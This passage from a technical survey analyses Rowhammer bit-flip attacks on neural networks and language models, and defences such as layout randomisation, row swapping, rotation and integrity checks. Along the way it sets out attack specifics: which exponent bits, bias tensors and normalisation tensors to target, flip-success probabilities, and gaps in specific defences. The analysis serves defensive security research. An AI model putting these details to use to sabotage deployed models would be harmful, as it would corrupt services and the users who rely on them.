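The new layout has to come from an undamaged copy of the original model or code. Rearranging the copy already in memory could save time, but any damaged weights would move to new positions along with the healthy ones.

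Rebuilding from a clean copy also removes earlier flips, which is useful even if the layout never leaks. Suppose an attacker makes 100 random flips an hour in a model where 0.01% of the bits are vulnerable. Without renewal, the model would contain 16,800 flips after a week, with an 81% chance that at least one had hit a vulnerable bit. With a fresh copy every hour, the model would never contain more than 100 flips, and that chance would never exceed 1%. The attacker would probably still hit a vulnerable bit at some point during the week, but the damage would last less than an hour.

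ObfusBFA builds new code from an intermediate form that the defender generates in advance, and this clean copy needs protection too. Operating systems keep recently read files in main memory, where Rowhammer can reach them, and a bit flip in the intermediate form would end up in every later build. Yan and colleagues don't say how to prevent this. The defender could verify the copy's checksum before each build and read the file again from disk if the checksum is wrong.

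A rebuilt library only takes effect when a program loads it, so the old layout remains in use until the program restarts. Yan and colleagues suggest running several instances of the model and updating them in turn. Intrusion detection systems that look for changed files will also raise an alarm at every renewal unless the defender updates the systems' records, a problem Shacham and colleagues noted with an earlier scheme that periodically recompiled programs.

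### Moving rows inside the memory

Memory hardware can apply the same idea to whole rows. In Randomized Row-Swap (RRS), a 2022 design by Saileshwar and colleagues, the memory swaps a heavily activated row with a random row in the same bank before it has been activated enough times to flip bits. Further accesses to the same address then activate a different physical row, with different neighbours. This spreads the attacker's activations over many places, so they don't build up next to the victim row.

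Later in 2022, Woo and colleagues presented Juggernaut, an access pattern that exploited the swaps themselves to defeat RRS in less than a day. Swapping a row requires the memory to activate it, and these extra activations added to the disturbance that RRS was supposed to limit. The same paper proposed Scalable and Secure Row-Swap (SRS), which avoids the extra activations and, by its designers' calculations, would resist attack for years.

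In *DNN-Defender*, Zhou, Ahmed and colleagues (2023) criticised both designs for moving the row that the attacker hammers but not the row that holds the weights. An attacker who knows how the rows are arranged can then hammer whichever row is now next to the weights. Assuming such an attacker, they calculated that even SRS fails within a day. This result differs greatly from that of Woo and colleagues, at least partly because the two groups made different assumptions about how much the attacker knows. SHADOW, a 2023 design by Wi and colleagues, shuffles the rows within each subarray (a section of a bank) and did much better in Zhou and colleagues' comparison.

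DNN-Defender moves the rows that contain the most vulnerable weights. To find them, the defender runs the progressive bit search on a copy of the model until accuracy collapses, then repeats it while excluding the bits already found. Each swap has four steps and uses a spare row in the same subarray:

1. The memory copies a randomly chosen row to the spare row.
2. It copies the vulnerable row to the random row's place.
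3. It copies the random row from the spare row to the vulnerable row's old place.
4. It copies a less important row to the spare row, where it can serve as the random row in the next swap.

The data never leave the memory chip, so each copy takes less than 100 nanoseconds. Copying also refreshes a row's charge, which cancels the effect of any hammering so far. The attacker must then start again next to the new location.

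DNN-Defender therefore does not depend on a secret layout. Zhou and colleagues assume that the attacker immediately knows where the vulnerable row has gone, so L is zero. The swaps only have to happen faster than F, which here is the time it takes to activate a row often enough to flip bits. They use a threshold of 4,800 activations, a value measured for recent low-power memory. At roughly 50 nanoseconds per activation, F is about a quarter of a millisecond, far less than software needs to renew a layout.

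This speed limits how much memory the design can protect. At a threshold of 4,000 activations, it can handle up to about 28,000 vulnerable rows, and at 1,000 activations only about 7,000. With rows of 8 KB, a common size in DDR4 modules, 28,000 rows hold about 230 MB. That is plenty for the image classifiers in the paper, but a language model with 7 billion 8-bit weights fills about 850,000 rows. The defender would have to choose a small fraction of them to protect, and the protection would depend on how well the search finds vulnerable bits.

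On a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10, Zhou and colleagues compared the accuracy left after attacks of different sizes:

| Defence | Flips attempted | Accuracy after attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 10.90% |
| RRS | 342 | 75.65% |
| SRS | 378 | 75.92% |
| SHADOW | 985 | 88.80% |
| DNN-Defender | 1,150 | 91.71% |

DNN-Defender's 91.71% accuracy is the same as the undamaged model's. Zhou and colleagues set it to protect exactly the 1,150 bits under attack, and their hardware model assumes that protected bits don't flip, so the result follows from the set-up. In a more informative test, the attacker could look for other bits after failing to flip the protected ones. On VGG-11, with 8,000 protected bits instead of 2,000, the attacker needed about six times as many additional flips to do the same damage. With 24,000 protected bits, the attack did little more harm than random flips.

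All of these results come from simulations rather than a physical chip. Zhou and colleagues simulated the circuits with a library for 45-nanometre manufacturing and passed the timings to programs that model a whole memory and computer. They also calculated that, at a threshold of 4,000 activations, DNN-Defender would hold out for about 1,180 days and SHADOW for 894. These figures depend on the assumptions about the attacker.

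Another paper from the same group, *DRAM-Locker* (Zhou, Ahmed and colleagues, 2023), shows how swaps could fail in real hardware. Its design blocks access to the rows next to important weights. If a program needs data from a blocked row, the memory first swaps the data into an unblocked one. In simulations of 10,000 swaps, none failed when the memory cells' components had their intended values, but 0.14% failed when the components deviated by up to 10%, and 9.6% when they deviated by up to 20%. DNN-Defender relies on the same kind of copying, and a faulty swap can damage the weights without any attacker.

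Row swapping works for both weights and code and needs no change to the model. It moves each row as a unit, so every bit keeps its position within the row. But unlike a shift by whole pages under ASLR, the move can happen after the attacker has matched a vulnerable bit to a flippable cell, and the new row has its flippable cells in other places. These designs need changes to the memory chips or the memory controller, so they can't protect machines and graphics cards already in use.

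## When a random fault still does damage

An attacker can still cause random faults even if the memory layout is perfectly hidden. The harm from a flipped bit depends on its role in encoding a number and on how much of the computation uses that number.

### One weight in two number formats

A 32-bit floating-point number has one sign bit, eight exponent bits and 23 fraction bits. Its value is

±(1 + fraction) · 2^(E − 127),

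where E is the integer that the exponent bits encode. Hong, Frigo and colleagues (2019), in *Terminal Brain Damage*, use the weight 0.15625 as an example. It equals 1.25 · 2⁻³, so E is 124, or 01111100 in binary. Flipping the top exponent bit gives 11111100, or 252, and the weight becomes 1.25 · 2¹²⁵, about 5 · 10³⁷. The flip has multiplied it by 2¹²⁸. Flipping the lowest fraction bit instead would change the weight by only 0.000000015.

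Nearly all trained weights lie between −1 and 1, where the top exponent bit is zero, so flipping that bit can make almost any weight in the network grow this much.

Storing weights as 8-bit integers limits the damage. Suppose the layer's scale factor Δ is 0.01, so its weights can range from −1.28 to 1.27. The model then stores 0.15625 as 16. Flipping the highest bit gives −112, or a weight of −1.12. This moves the weight by 1.28, about half the range, which is the most a single flip can move it in this format.

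### Random flips in floating-point models

Hong and colleagues flipped bits one at a time in 19 image classifiers with 32-bit weights. They called a weight vulnerable if flipping one of its bits could make the model lose more than a tenth of its accuracy. In 18 of the 19 networks, between 40% and 51% of the weights were vulnerable. About half were not vulnerable because most of these networks use ReLU, which usually removes the effect of a huge negative weight. In the one network whose activation function lets negative values through, 99% were vulnerable.

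For VGG-16, a large ImageNet classifier, the share was 42%, counting only flips of the top exponent bit. That bit is one of 32 in each weight, so about 1.3% of all bits were vulnerable. By the earlier formula, 20 random flips have a 23% chance of hitting at least one vulnerable bit, and 53 flips have an even chance. Shifting the layout by whole weights still lets an attacker flip only top exponent bits, and 42% of those flips succeed.

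Hong and colleagues also simulated a Rowhammer attacker who could not control where the flips landed. They took the positions of real flips from a database of 12 memory setups and applied them to a program running VGG-16. For each setup, they made 25 runs of up to 300 hammering attempts. On average, the model lost more than a tenth of its accuracy in 15.6 of the 25 runs. The most vulnerable setup had 24 such runs. Another had only one, but in that run a single flip removed 99.9% of the model's accuracy. Layout randomisation would not have helped, because the attacker wasn't targeting particular locations in memory.

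Hong and colleagues tested 8-bit numbers on LeNet-5, a much smaller network that recognises handwritten digits. In the floating-point version, 49% of the parameters (weights and biases) were vulnerable, but none of the 62,600 were in the 8-bit version. This test covered only single flips, and they did not repeat the Rowhammer simulation on a quantised model.

More recent work also suggests that 8-bit weights tolerate unguided flips. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) examines models that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. Unguided flips in the quantised weights left the robot's actions essentially unchanged, but flips chosen by a gradient search reduced its task success to zero.

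Many language models still run on 16-bit floating-point numbers, which have the same weakness as 32-bit ones. *SBFA* (2025) describes a search for the single most damaging bit flip in a language model. In models stored in BF16, a 16-bit format with eight exponent bits, one flip typically did the greatest possible damage. The same was true of 8-bit models when the search could also choose bits in the arrays they keep in floating point.

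Those faults were in chosen bits. For random faults, *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) reports that the language model Phi's average accuracy over 13 benchmarks was 64.0% with one random flip and 61.9% with two flips in the same weight. An average can hide rare, severe failures. If a ruined run scores close to zero, the two-point drop could mean that about 3% more of the runs were ruined.

### The small tensors that stay in 32 bits

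Quantised models usually keep some numbers in a larger format. A quantised layer multiplies 8-bit inputs by 8-bit weights and adds up the products in a 32-bit integer, since a smaller one could overflow. It then adds the bias, which is also stored as a 32-bit integer. Language models often keep their normalisation weights, which rescale the values passed between layers, as 32-bit floating-point numbers. Models have few biases and normalisation weights compared with their other weights, so storing them in the larger format takes little extra memory.

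Flipping bit k of a bias with scale factor s changes the bias by s · 2ᵏ. The scale s is the product of the input scale and the weight scale. If the input scale is 0.02 and the weight scale is 0.01, s is 0.0002, and flipping bit 30 changes the bias by about 215,000. Flipping one bit of a weight in the same layer changes the weight by at most 1.28.

The layer's outputs are 8-bit numbers too, so the program clips values that don't fit. If the outputs can range from −6.4 to 6.35, flipping any of the upper 16 of a bias's 32 bits pushes its channel to one end of that range for practically every input, which disables the channel.

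Abumandour and colleagues exploited this weakness in an untargeted attack called CoarseHammer. They first flipped single random bits in six quantised convolutional networks, five for images and one for spoken commands. The average squared change in the network's raw scores was 65 to 12,000 times as large for the median bias tensor as for the median 8-bit tensor. In ResNet-18, the median flip in a high-precision tensor lowered accuracy by 75 percentage points, while the median flip in an 8-bit tensor did not lower it.

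They then compared flips spread over the whole model with flips confined to the high-precision tensors. Up to 64 random flips spread over the whole model left the median accuracy of five of the six networks almost unchanged. The exception was DS-CNN, the speech network, which fell to chance accuracy in 33.4% of runs. It is so small that high-precision tensors make up 9.7% of its bits. Four language models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters fell to chance accuracy in at most 12.5% of runs.

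When Abumandour and colleagues drew the flips only from the high-precision tensors, the convolutional networks fell to chance accuracy within 32 flips in at least 89.8% of runs. The language models did so within 64 flips in at least 81.5% of runs. For the most resistant models, the median successful run needed 14 flips for ResNet-50 and 24 for Qwen2.5-1.5B. The attacker needed only the sizes and types of the tensors, not the weights, gradients or test data.

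These figures assume that every attempted flip succeeds, so they measure how fragile the models are rather than how easily an attacker can reach the bits.

### One exact bit or any bit

An attacker who needs one exact bit must find a physical page with a flippable cell at that bit's offset. If each cell is flippable with probability p and the attacker has mapped m pages, at least one page fits with probability

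1 − (1 − p)^m.

If any of ℓ bits on the target page will do, each mapped page offers ℓ chances, and the probability rises to

1 − (1 − p)^(m·ℓ).

Abumandour and colleagues considered 1 GiB of mapped memory (262,144 pages) in which one cell in 100 million is flippable. They calculated that the probability of being able to flip one exact bit was 0.0026, while the probability of being able to flip at least one bit in the high-precision tensors of the six convolutional networks was between 0.948 and 1.000. The lower end corresponds to about 1,130 suitable bits per page, the equivalent of only 35 biases.

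Few modules are that hard to attack. In an earlier survey of 40 DDR4 modules, the least vulnerable had 11 flippable cells per 100 million, and the median module had 3,300. On the median module, an attacker who needs to flip one exact bit would almost certainly find a suitable page. The difference is still large for attacks that need many exact bits. If 13 bits lie on 13 different pages and the attacker divides the mapped memory among them, the probability of finding a suitable page for all 13 is about 1 in 12,000.

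### The attack with ASLR switched on

Abumandour and colleagues' earlier-mentioned test under ASLR was a CoarseHammer attack on a desktop computer whose memory had built-in protection against Rowhammer. It used 16 physical pages with known flippable cells:

| Model | Accuracy before | Median accuracy after | Chance accuracy | Average flips in the tensors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-8 | 78.0% | 10.5% | 11.2% | 2.7 |
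| ResNet-18 | 95.9% | 9.3% | 11.2% | 11.7 |
| ResNet-50 | 96.1% | 21.6% | 11.2% | 9.7 |
| MobileNetV1 | 85.4% | 52.8% | 50% | 3.9 |
| DS-CNN | 92.0% | 9.9% | 9.6% | 2.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60.4% | 25.0% | 25% | 66.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 56.5% | 25.0% | 25% | 64.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 62.2% | 25.0% | 25% | 66.3 |
| Phi-4-Mini | 63.3% | 25.0% | 25% | 67.0 |

In small networks, the sensitive tensors fill only part of a page, and many flips miss them. With four pages instead of 16, ResNet-8 and DS-CNN received a useful flip in fewer than half the attempts. The normalisation tensors of language models fill whole pages, so nearly every flip is useful.

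### Does this defeat layout randomisation?

Abumandour and colleagues argue that HammerDodger and ObfusBFA would fail against CoarseHammer. CoarseHammer can use a flip in any bit of its target tensors, so it does not need the exact positions that both defences hide. They did not run the attack against either defence.

The argument is convincing for channel shuffling, which changes the order of the biases within a tensor but not the tensor's size or the bits' sensitivity. However, HammerDodger's monitor should detect when accuracy falls to chance and reload the model. The attacker could repeat the attack after each reload, but would not cause the lasting damage that the argument implies.

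The case against ObfusBFA is less clear. Its dummy neurons lengthen the bias tensors and its dummy layers can add new ones, which changes the memory requests that a CoarseHammer attacker has to predict. An attacker who expects the original sizes might therefore hit the wrong pages, but could adjust after learning the new sizes through a side channel. Yan and colleagues search for vulnerable weights only in convolutional and linear layers, so ObfusBFA's final check does not cover normalisation weights.

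Small shifts do little to protect large tensors. In a language model that is 3,072 values wide, one normalisation tensor takes up 12,288 bytes, or three pages. Moving it by a few hundred bytes changes what lies at its edges, but a bit flip in the middle still hits the tensor.

Spreading the sensitive values over more pages would help only on memory with very few flippable cells. If every bias had a page to itself, ℓ would be 32, and the probability in the example above would fall from at least 95% to 8%. On the median DDR4 module, the probability would still be close to 100%.

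A defender could instead scatter the sensitive values at secret positions among all the 8-bit weights. An attacker could then do no more damage than by flipping random bits across the whole model, an effect Abumandour and colleagues have measured. Flipping 64 bits would barely affect five of the six convolutional networks, but DS-CNN would still collapse in a third of runs.

Nobody appears to have built such a layout. The program would have to collect the scattered values before using them, and the collected copy would be a new target if it stayed in memory.

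Storing the other weights in fewer bits doesn't help, because the sensitive tensors stay in 32 bits. CoarseHammer succeeded in 96% of runs on Llama-3.2-3B with either 6-bit or 4-bit weights. Clipping unusually large values did not change its success rate, since quantised layers already clip their outputs to nearly the same limits. With stricter limits for each channel, the success rate fell from 89.8% to 66.5% on ResNet-50 but stayed above 96% on the other five networks.

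### Rare disasters in 8-bit weights

Random faults in 8-bit weights can also ruin a language model. For *Rotated Robustness*, a March 2026 preprint since revised, Liu and Chen flipped each bit in the linear layers of OPT-125M, a small language model, with a probability of 3 in 10,000. The undamaged model has a perplexity of about 25, a measure that rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. Perplexity rose above 100 in 26 of 500 trials, which they counted as catastrophic failures, and reached 6,442 in the worst trial.

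The 5.2% failure rate reflects the large number of flips in each trial, about 200,000, because these layers hold roughly 85 million weights. If each failure came from a single bit, only about 180 of the 680 million bits could cause one. A thousand random flips would then have about a 1 in 4,000 chance of hitting such a bit.

Results were similar for larger models. At the same rate of flips, Qwen2.5-7B failed in 3.4% of 1,000 trials, and three other models failed in 0.1% or 0.2%. Qwen2.5-7B received almost 16 million flips per trial, about 20 times the density that GPUThor reached on the RTX A6000. At GPUThor's density, its failure rate should be below 0.2% if each failure comes from a single bit.

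Up to 12.5% of Abumandour and colleagues' runs on language models failed after 64 or fewer random flips. High-precision tensors can explain only part of this, because they hold less than 0.04% of the bits and 64 flips have at most a 2.5% chance of hitting one. The scale factors are a more likely cause. Language models often store a scale factor for each short block of weights, commonly as a floating-point number, and a flip in its exponent can enlarge every weight in the block. Liu and Chen excluded scale factors from their test. Abumandour and colleagues drew flips from every parameter tensor but do not break down the failures by cause.

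In some newer compression formats, one flipped bit can alter many more weights. *Security-Enhanced Seed-Based Weight Quantization for Large Language Models* (2026) counts how many weights one selected bit flip alters in a layer of Llama-3-8B. The flip altered one weight in the uncompressed layer and 70 in AWQ, a common compressed format. Seed-based formats regenerate blocks of weights from short stored numbers. In a simulation of two such formats, the fault spread to later blocks and altered 7.3 million weights in one and 16.8 million in the other, or 99.99% of the layer. If most bits in a format had effects on this scale, random faults could no longer be assumed harmless.

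### Outlier channels and rotation

Liu and Chen traced some of the OPT-125M failures to single bits, all in weights that multiply the same input channel, number 706. Its values reach about 6, while those of the surrounding channels mostly stay between −0.2 and 0.2. An error in a weight affects the output in proportion to the value the weight multiplies:

change in output = channel value × change in weight.

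The same flip therefore does about 30 times as much damage in channel 706 as in an ordinary channel. Flipping the highest bit of one weight in channel 706 raised the model's perplexity from 25 to about 2,480. The researchers found similar bits in two larger models, where the weight also belonged to the channel with the largest values in its layer. In one of these models, Qwen2.5-7B, a single flip raised the perplexity from 6 to 428,000.

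Their defence spreads the influence of these outlier channels over many others. If x holds a layer's inputs, W its weights, and Q is a rotation matrix, so that QQᵀ is the identity matrix, then

xW = (xQ)(QᵀW).

The defender stores QᵀW instead of the original weights, and the program rotates the inputs during each run. The output stays the same apart from small rounding errors.

The basic step mixes two channels with values a and b into (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2. For example, channels with values 6 and 0 both become 4.24. Each further round doubles the number of channels that share the large value and divides each share by √2. After nine rounds, the 6 is spread over 512 channels, with 0.27 in each. With the earlier scale factor of 0.01, flipping a weight's highest bit would then cause an error of 0.34 instead of 7.7. Other channels' contributions can add to these values, so the rotation does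 not guarantee that every value is small.

With rotation, none of the four larger models failed in 1,000 trials. This is strong evidence only for Qwen2.5-7B, which had failed 34 times without rotation, because the others had failed only once or twice. QuaRot, an older rotation method meant for compression, also had no failures, so the benefit against random faults may come from rotation in general rather than this particular design.

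Rotation also helped against the progressive bit search, even though the attacker could run the search on the protected model. Without protection, all eight models exceeded a perplexity of 100 within 2 to 18 flips. With rotation, six stayed below that level for all 100 flips tested. In a separate test, an attacker who knew the rotation needed between 1,906 and 12,197 flips to reproduce the effect of one original single-bit fault. More efficient attacks may exist, as Liu and Chen acknowledge.

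Rotation makes a random fault less harmful without relying on a secret, so a defender could combine it with a hidden layout. But it leaves out the normalisation weights, which are CoarseHammer's main target in language models. Normalisation scales each channel by its own factor, and the result generally depends on whether scaling or rotation comes first. The method also doesn't protect the scale factors, the embeddings (the tables that turn words into numbers) or the data that describe the rotation.

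### Crashes

A random fault can also stop the program. Among the OpenBLAS jumps whose reversal had a visible effect, crashes and timeouts outnumbered accuracy losses. Bit flips can also hit the records a program uses to track its memory, or other internal data of the software that runs the model.

Such crashes were rare in the Rowhammer experiments because the model takes up most of the program's memory. Hong and colleagues recorded 6 crashes in 300 simulated runs. In CoarseHammer's desktop tests with 16 pages, the crash rate was below 3% for the convolutional networks. The language models never crashed, even with 128 pages, because stray flips mostly landed in their large high-precision tensors.

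Layout randomisation does not reduce this risk, because moving code or data does not make its sensitive bits any less sensitive. An attacker who only wants a crash can keep trying. At a crash rate of 2% per attempt, 35 attempts give an even chance of at least one crash. Restarting the program loads a clean copy, but a large language model can take minutes to load, during which the service is unavailable.

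## What layout randomisation costs

Dummy operations take up memory and processor time, and every new layout needs a rebuild or a reload. Yan and colleagues measured small runtime overheads for ObfusBFA, but only on image classifiers running on a server with a 32-core AMD processor. They used a graphics card for training, not for the timings.

Two projects from 2013 give a comparison for code. In *Profile-guided Automated Software Diversity*, Homescu, Neisius and colleagues inserted at most one NOP before each instruction in SPEC CPU 2006, a standard set of benchmark programs. Curtsinger and Berger's tool, *STABILIZER*, places a program's functions, stack and heap objects at random and keeps moving the functions and the stack while the program runs.

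| Method | Test programs | Change in running time | Change in file size |
|---|---|---|---|
| ObfusBFA, NOPs in OpenBLAS | 3 classifiers under C++, 3 compiler settings | −13.2% to +5.02% | +0.03% to +0.37% |
| ObfusBFA, NOPs in TVM executables | 3 classifiers | −0.55% to +4.45% | +0.69% to +10.69% |
| ObfusBFA, dummies in the weights | ResNet-20 | +6.6% | – |
| HammerDodger, reordered channels | image classifiers | +0.8% | – |
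| DeepShuffle, new channel order for every run | image classifiers on FPGAs | +2.5% | – |
| RREC, rotated bits | image classifiers | +5.8% | – |
| NOPs before 50% of instructions | SPEC CPU 2006 | about +8% | – |
| NOPs before 30% of instructions | SPEC CPU 2006 | just under +5% | – |
| NOPs before 0–30% of instructions, fewest in busy code | SPEC CPU 2006 | about +1% | – |
| Functions and stack moved during the run | SPEC CPU 2006 | under +7% (median) | – |

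The rows come from different machines and programs, so readers can't use them to rank the methods. Yan and colleagues took the figures for HammerDodger, DeepShuffle and RREC from the original papers.

The 10.69% growth is only 39 KB because that TVM executable is less than 400 KB. OpenBLAS is about 13 MB, so a similar number of NOPs increases its size by a very small percentage.

### Why some programs ran faster

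Six of the nine OpenBLAS builds ran faster with the defence than without it. NOPs add work, but they also change where the instructions after them begin, which can affect how fast the processor runs them.

As *Loop Alignment* (2021) explains, a processor fetches instructions in chunks of 16, 32 or 64 bytes, depending on the processor model. A 32-byte loop that starts at a multiple of 32 fits into one 32-byte chunk. If a NOP shifts it by one byte, the loop straddles two chunks, and the processor may need an extra fetch on every pass. A NOP can also speed up a badly aligned loop by moving it to a better position. *MAO* (Raman, Thuresson and Vachharajani, 2011) reports that a single NOP can change a program's speed significantly. Yan and colleagues also suspect that alignment is why the TVM build of ResNet-50 was slightly faster.

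One random layout may run faster than the original and the next may run slower. ResNet-50 ran 3.9% faster with 33,494 NOPs and the compiler setting O2, but 5% slower with 5,272 NOPs and O3. The build with six times as many NOPs did better, which suggests that the time spent executing them isn't the main cause of the slowdown. An operator who renews the layout every ten minutes uses 144 layouts a day, so the overall effect on speed is the average across them.

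Ten runs of one build can't measure the average across layouts. Curtsinger and Berger point out that a compiled program is a single sample from all its possible layouts, however often it runs. In their tests, changing only the order in which the linker joined the compiled files slowed programs by up to 57%. They consider 30 random layouts typical for a sound comparison. Yan and colleagues list one NOP count for each combination of network and compiler setting, which suggests that they timed one layout for each. Homescu and colleagues built five versions of every benchmark and ran each version three times. They attributed the one small gain they saw, under 0.5%, to noise.

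The OpenBLAS results also show signs of ordinary noise. The 13.2% gain on ResNet-20 is 8 milliseconds out of about 60, and Yan and colleagues don't report the spread between runs. They also recorded 1,132 KB less memory use for a ResNet-50 build, although its library had grown by 23 KB. NOPs can't free a megabyte of memory, so something else must have varied between the measurements.

A true slowdown of a few per cent could easily go undetected in such data. The SPEC results are a better guide, though they cover other kinds of program. ObfusBFA inserts far fewer NOPs than Homescu and colleagues would in a library of this size, so its average slowdown is probably at the low end of their range. But it doesn't spare the busiest routines, and in the SPEC tests sparing them cut one speech-recognition program's slowdown from 25% to 1%.

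### What dummies add to the weights

The 6.6% for weights is an average over 100 runs on the whole CIFAR-10 test set, so it is more reliable than the code timings. It is unclear how well it applies to other networks, because ResNet-20 is tiny and the fixed overhead of starting an extra layer is a larger share of the running time in a small network than in a large one.

The overhead grows with the number of places that receive a dummy. Yan and colleagues found that an insertion probability below 0.3 was enough in most cases, but they don't report how well the defence worked at different probabilities, so operators can't tell how much protection they would lose by lowering the probability to reduce overhead.

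The kind of dummy affects the overhead even more. In image classifiers, ObfusBFA keeps identity layers small by using 1 × 1 filters. For c channels, an identity layer has c² weights and an ordinary layer with 3 × 3 filters has 9c², so the identity layer adds about 11% to the ordinary layer's weights and arithmetic. Language models use fully connected layers, where this saving isn't available.

Take a transformer that is 4,096 values wide. A typical feed-forward block expands these to 16,384 values and then reduces them to 4,096 again, which takes

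2 · 4,096 · 16,384 = 134,217,728 weights.

One dummy neuron in the middle of the block needs 4,096 incoming and 4,096 outgoing weights, or 8,192 in total. An identity layer needs the square of its width:

| Addition | Extra weights | Share of the block |
|---|---|---|
| 16 dummy neurons | 131,072 | 0.1% |
| Identity layer, 4,096 wide | 16,777,216 | 12.5% |
| Identity layer, 16,384 wide | 268,435,456 | 200% |

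The narrower identity layer adds 128 times as many weights as the 16 neurons. The last row is what ObfusBFA's usual placement would produce, because it inserts identity layers directly after an activation function, and in this block the signal is 16,384 values wide at that point. (Many recent language models have three matrices in each feed-forward block instead of two. A dummy neuron then needs 12,288 weights, which is still very little.)

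When a language model writes an answer for one user, it multiplies each matrix by one vector at a time. NVIDIA's *Matrix Multiplication Background User's Guide* classes such products as limited by memory speed rather than arithmetic. Their running time therefore grows roughly with the number of weights the GPU reads, so the 4,096-wide identity layer should slow its block by about an eighth.

The dummy neurons add little overhead, but at this width they also change fewer page offsets than their number suggests. With 8-bit weights, each one adds 4,096 bytes, exactly one page, to each of the two matrices, so everything stored after the block keeps its page offset. Within the block, only the second matrix gets new offsets, and only if the program stores it row by row, so that each row grows by 16 bytes. As with identity layers, spare bytes between the tensors would solve this without adding any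 arithmetic.

### Matrix sizes that suit a GPU

Adding even 0.1% more weights can slow a GPU considerably if the new matrix's dimensions don't suit the hardware. GPUs divide a matrix into tiles and multiply them using special circuits called Tensor Cores. NVIDIA recommends that each side of a matrix be a multiple of 16 bytes, and ideally of 128 bytes on the A100. For 16-bit weights, that means multiples of 8 and 64 weights.

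Adding 16 dummy neurons widens the block from 16,384 to 16,400, which is a multiple of 8 but not of 64. Adding 5 gives 16,389, an odd number, which suits the card worst.

Tiles also cause waste at the edges of a matrix, though this hardly matters when the matrix is large. With tiles 128 values wide, the block needs 129 columns of tiles instead of 128. The slowdown can be severe for small matrices. In one of Nvidia's tests on an A100, widening a matrix from 1,536 to 1,544 roughly doubled the running time. The original matrix had filled all 108 of the card's processing units exactly once, and the extra columns needed a second round in which most units were idle. That test used a fixed tile size, whereas Nvidia's library normally uses the size predicted to be fastest.

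In *Why Smaller Is Slower?*, Xin, Lyu and colleagues (2026) measured how awkward matrix sizes affect the speed of a language model, Llama-3-8B. One of their compression methods removes neurons from the feed-forward blocks, which changes the matrix sizes just as adding dummy neurons does. It removed 15% of the parameters and left 17% of the weights in matrices of awkward size. On an A100, the smaller model took 38% longer than the full one to process a prompt of 1,024 tokens (word fragments). When they chose sizes that suited the card, within the same parameter limit, the model was 12% faster than the full one.

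The slowdown was 19% for a prompt of 128 tokens. A size that was not a multiple of 8 slowed single multiplications by up to 30% for large matrices and by about 12% for a matrix times a vector. Attention, the part of a transformer that relates tokens to one another, was more sensitive. Increasing the size of each attention head from 128 to 129 made it about 90% slower, because PyTorch switched to a slower routine. A defender should therefore keep the size of the attention heads unchanged. Xin and colleagues found the same pattern on the newer H100, with even larger slowdowns in attention.

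One remedy is to add neurons only in convenient multiples, but this makes the layout easier to guess. A defender who adds up to 256 dummy neurons to a block can choose from 257 possible counts, but from only 33 if the count must be a multiple of 8, and five if it must be a multiple of 64. The dummies' positions among the real neurons can still vary. Reordering the neurons avoids the problem because it leaves every matrix the same size.

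It is not yet known how much a randomised layout would slow a large language model on a modern GPU. In the 2025 version of their paper, Yan and colleagues did not time a large language model or use a modern GPU. Xin and colleagues come closest, but they tested one model in plain PyTorch, without the optimised software that commercial services use. They also timed only how long the model took to process the prompt, not how long it took to write the answer, which takes most of the time when answers are long.

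### Rebuilding and reloading

Renewing the code takes little machine time. Each rebuild of OpenBLAS takes about 0.8 seconds, so rebuilding every ten minutes occupies the machine for 0.13% of the time. Rebuilding every 20 seconds would occupy it for only about 4%.

Unlike code, weights take a long time to re-randomise when the model is large. Yan and colleagues describe the change of layout at loading as almost instantaneous, which is plausible for a ResNet-20 of some 270 KB. But a language model with 70 billion 16-bit weights fills 140 GB. Reading that from a disk at 5 GB per second takes 28 seconds, before the program has rearranged the weights or copied them to the graphics cards. If the model were reloaded every ten minutes to renew its layout, loading would take up at least 4.7% of the time. Renewing the layout every 20 seconds, which would be practical for code, is impossible here because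 the model takes longer than that to load.

The service also has to keep running during the switch. If the operator loads the new copy while the old one is still running, the two need 280 GB together in this example. If several instances of the model switch one at a time instead, as Yan and colleagues suggest, the others must handle all the requests in the meantime. With four instances, a quarter of the capacity would be missing for nearly two minutes out of every ten. An instance should also finish the answers it is generating before it stops, so a long answer keeps the old layout in use past its planned end.

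A program doesn't necessarily have to restart to change its code layout. Curtsinger and Berger's tool moves functions every half second by default. It puts a trap at the start of each function, and when the program next calls that function, the tool copies it to a new random place and runs it from there. But it moves each function as a whole, so a jump instruction stays the same distance from the function's start. The tool also doesn't move heap objects once it has placed them, so it would not renew the layout of weights on the heap.

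### Shared memory and debugging

Processes that each have their own fine-grained layout can no longer share one copy of a library, as Backes and Nürnberger point out in *Oxymoron* (2014). A hundred processes that each load all of a 13 MB OpenBLAS would need 1.3 GB for it instead of 13 MB.

With ObfusBFA, all programs on a machine can load the same altered library instead of each process needing its own layout, so the operating system can share the library as before. This takes little extra memory, since the old and new versions coexist only until the last program has restarted. But a single leak of the shared layout exposes every program that uses it.

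Sharing matters more for weights. On a server without a GPU, four worker processes can share one copy of a 16 GB model file if they all map it into memory the same way, but they need 64 GB if each has its own layout. Most operators would probably accept a common layout to save that memory.

Debugging also becomes harder. A crash report gives the address of the faulty instruction, but the same address belongs to different code in each build. To interpret the report, developers need the record of where the NOPs were in that build. Renewing the layout every ten minutes produces about a thousand records a week, and the record for the current build has to stay secret.

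Some faults will also be hard to reproduce. A bug that appears only when two pieces of code are in certain positions, or a slowdown caused by poor alignment, may disappear with the next layout. To reproduce such faults, developers can recreate the old layout from its record on a separate machine, which is another reason to keep the records after a renewal.

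## How cryptographic integrity checks compare

Layout randomisation gives the operator no sign that an attack has taken place. An integrity check can reveal one by comparing the stored bits with a reference value the defender computed beforehand. If the check is cryptographic, it works even when the attacker knows where each weight is.

### Hashes, MACs and hash trees

A cryptographic hash function turns data of any length into a short value. The widely used SHA-256, for example, produces 256 bits. Changing one bit of the data changes about half the bits of the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same SHA-256 hash. The defender hashes the intact weights, stores the hash as a reference, and later hashes the weights in memory again. If the two hashes differ, something has changed.

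Anyone can compute a hash, so the reference hash must be stored where an attacker can't overwrite it. Otherwise, the attacker could replace it with the hash of the damaged model. This is hard with Rowhammer alone, because about 128 of the 256 reference bits would have to flip while the others stay unchanged.

A message authentication code (MAC) also depends on a secret key:

tag = MAC(key, data).

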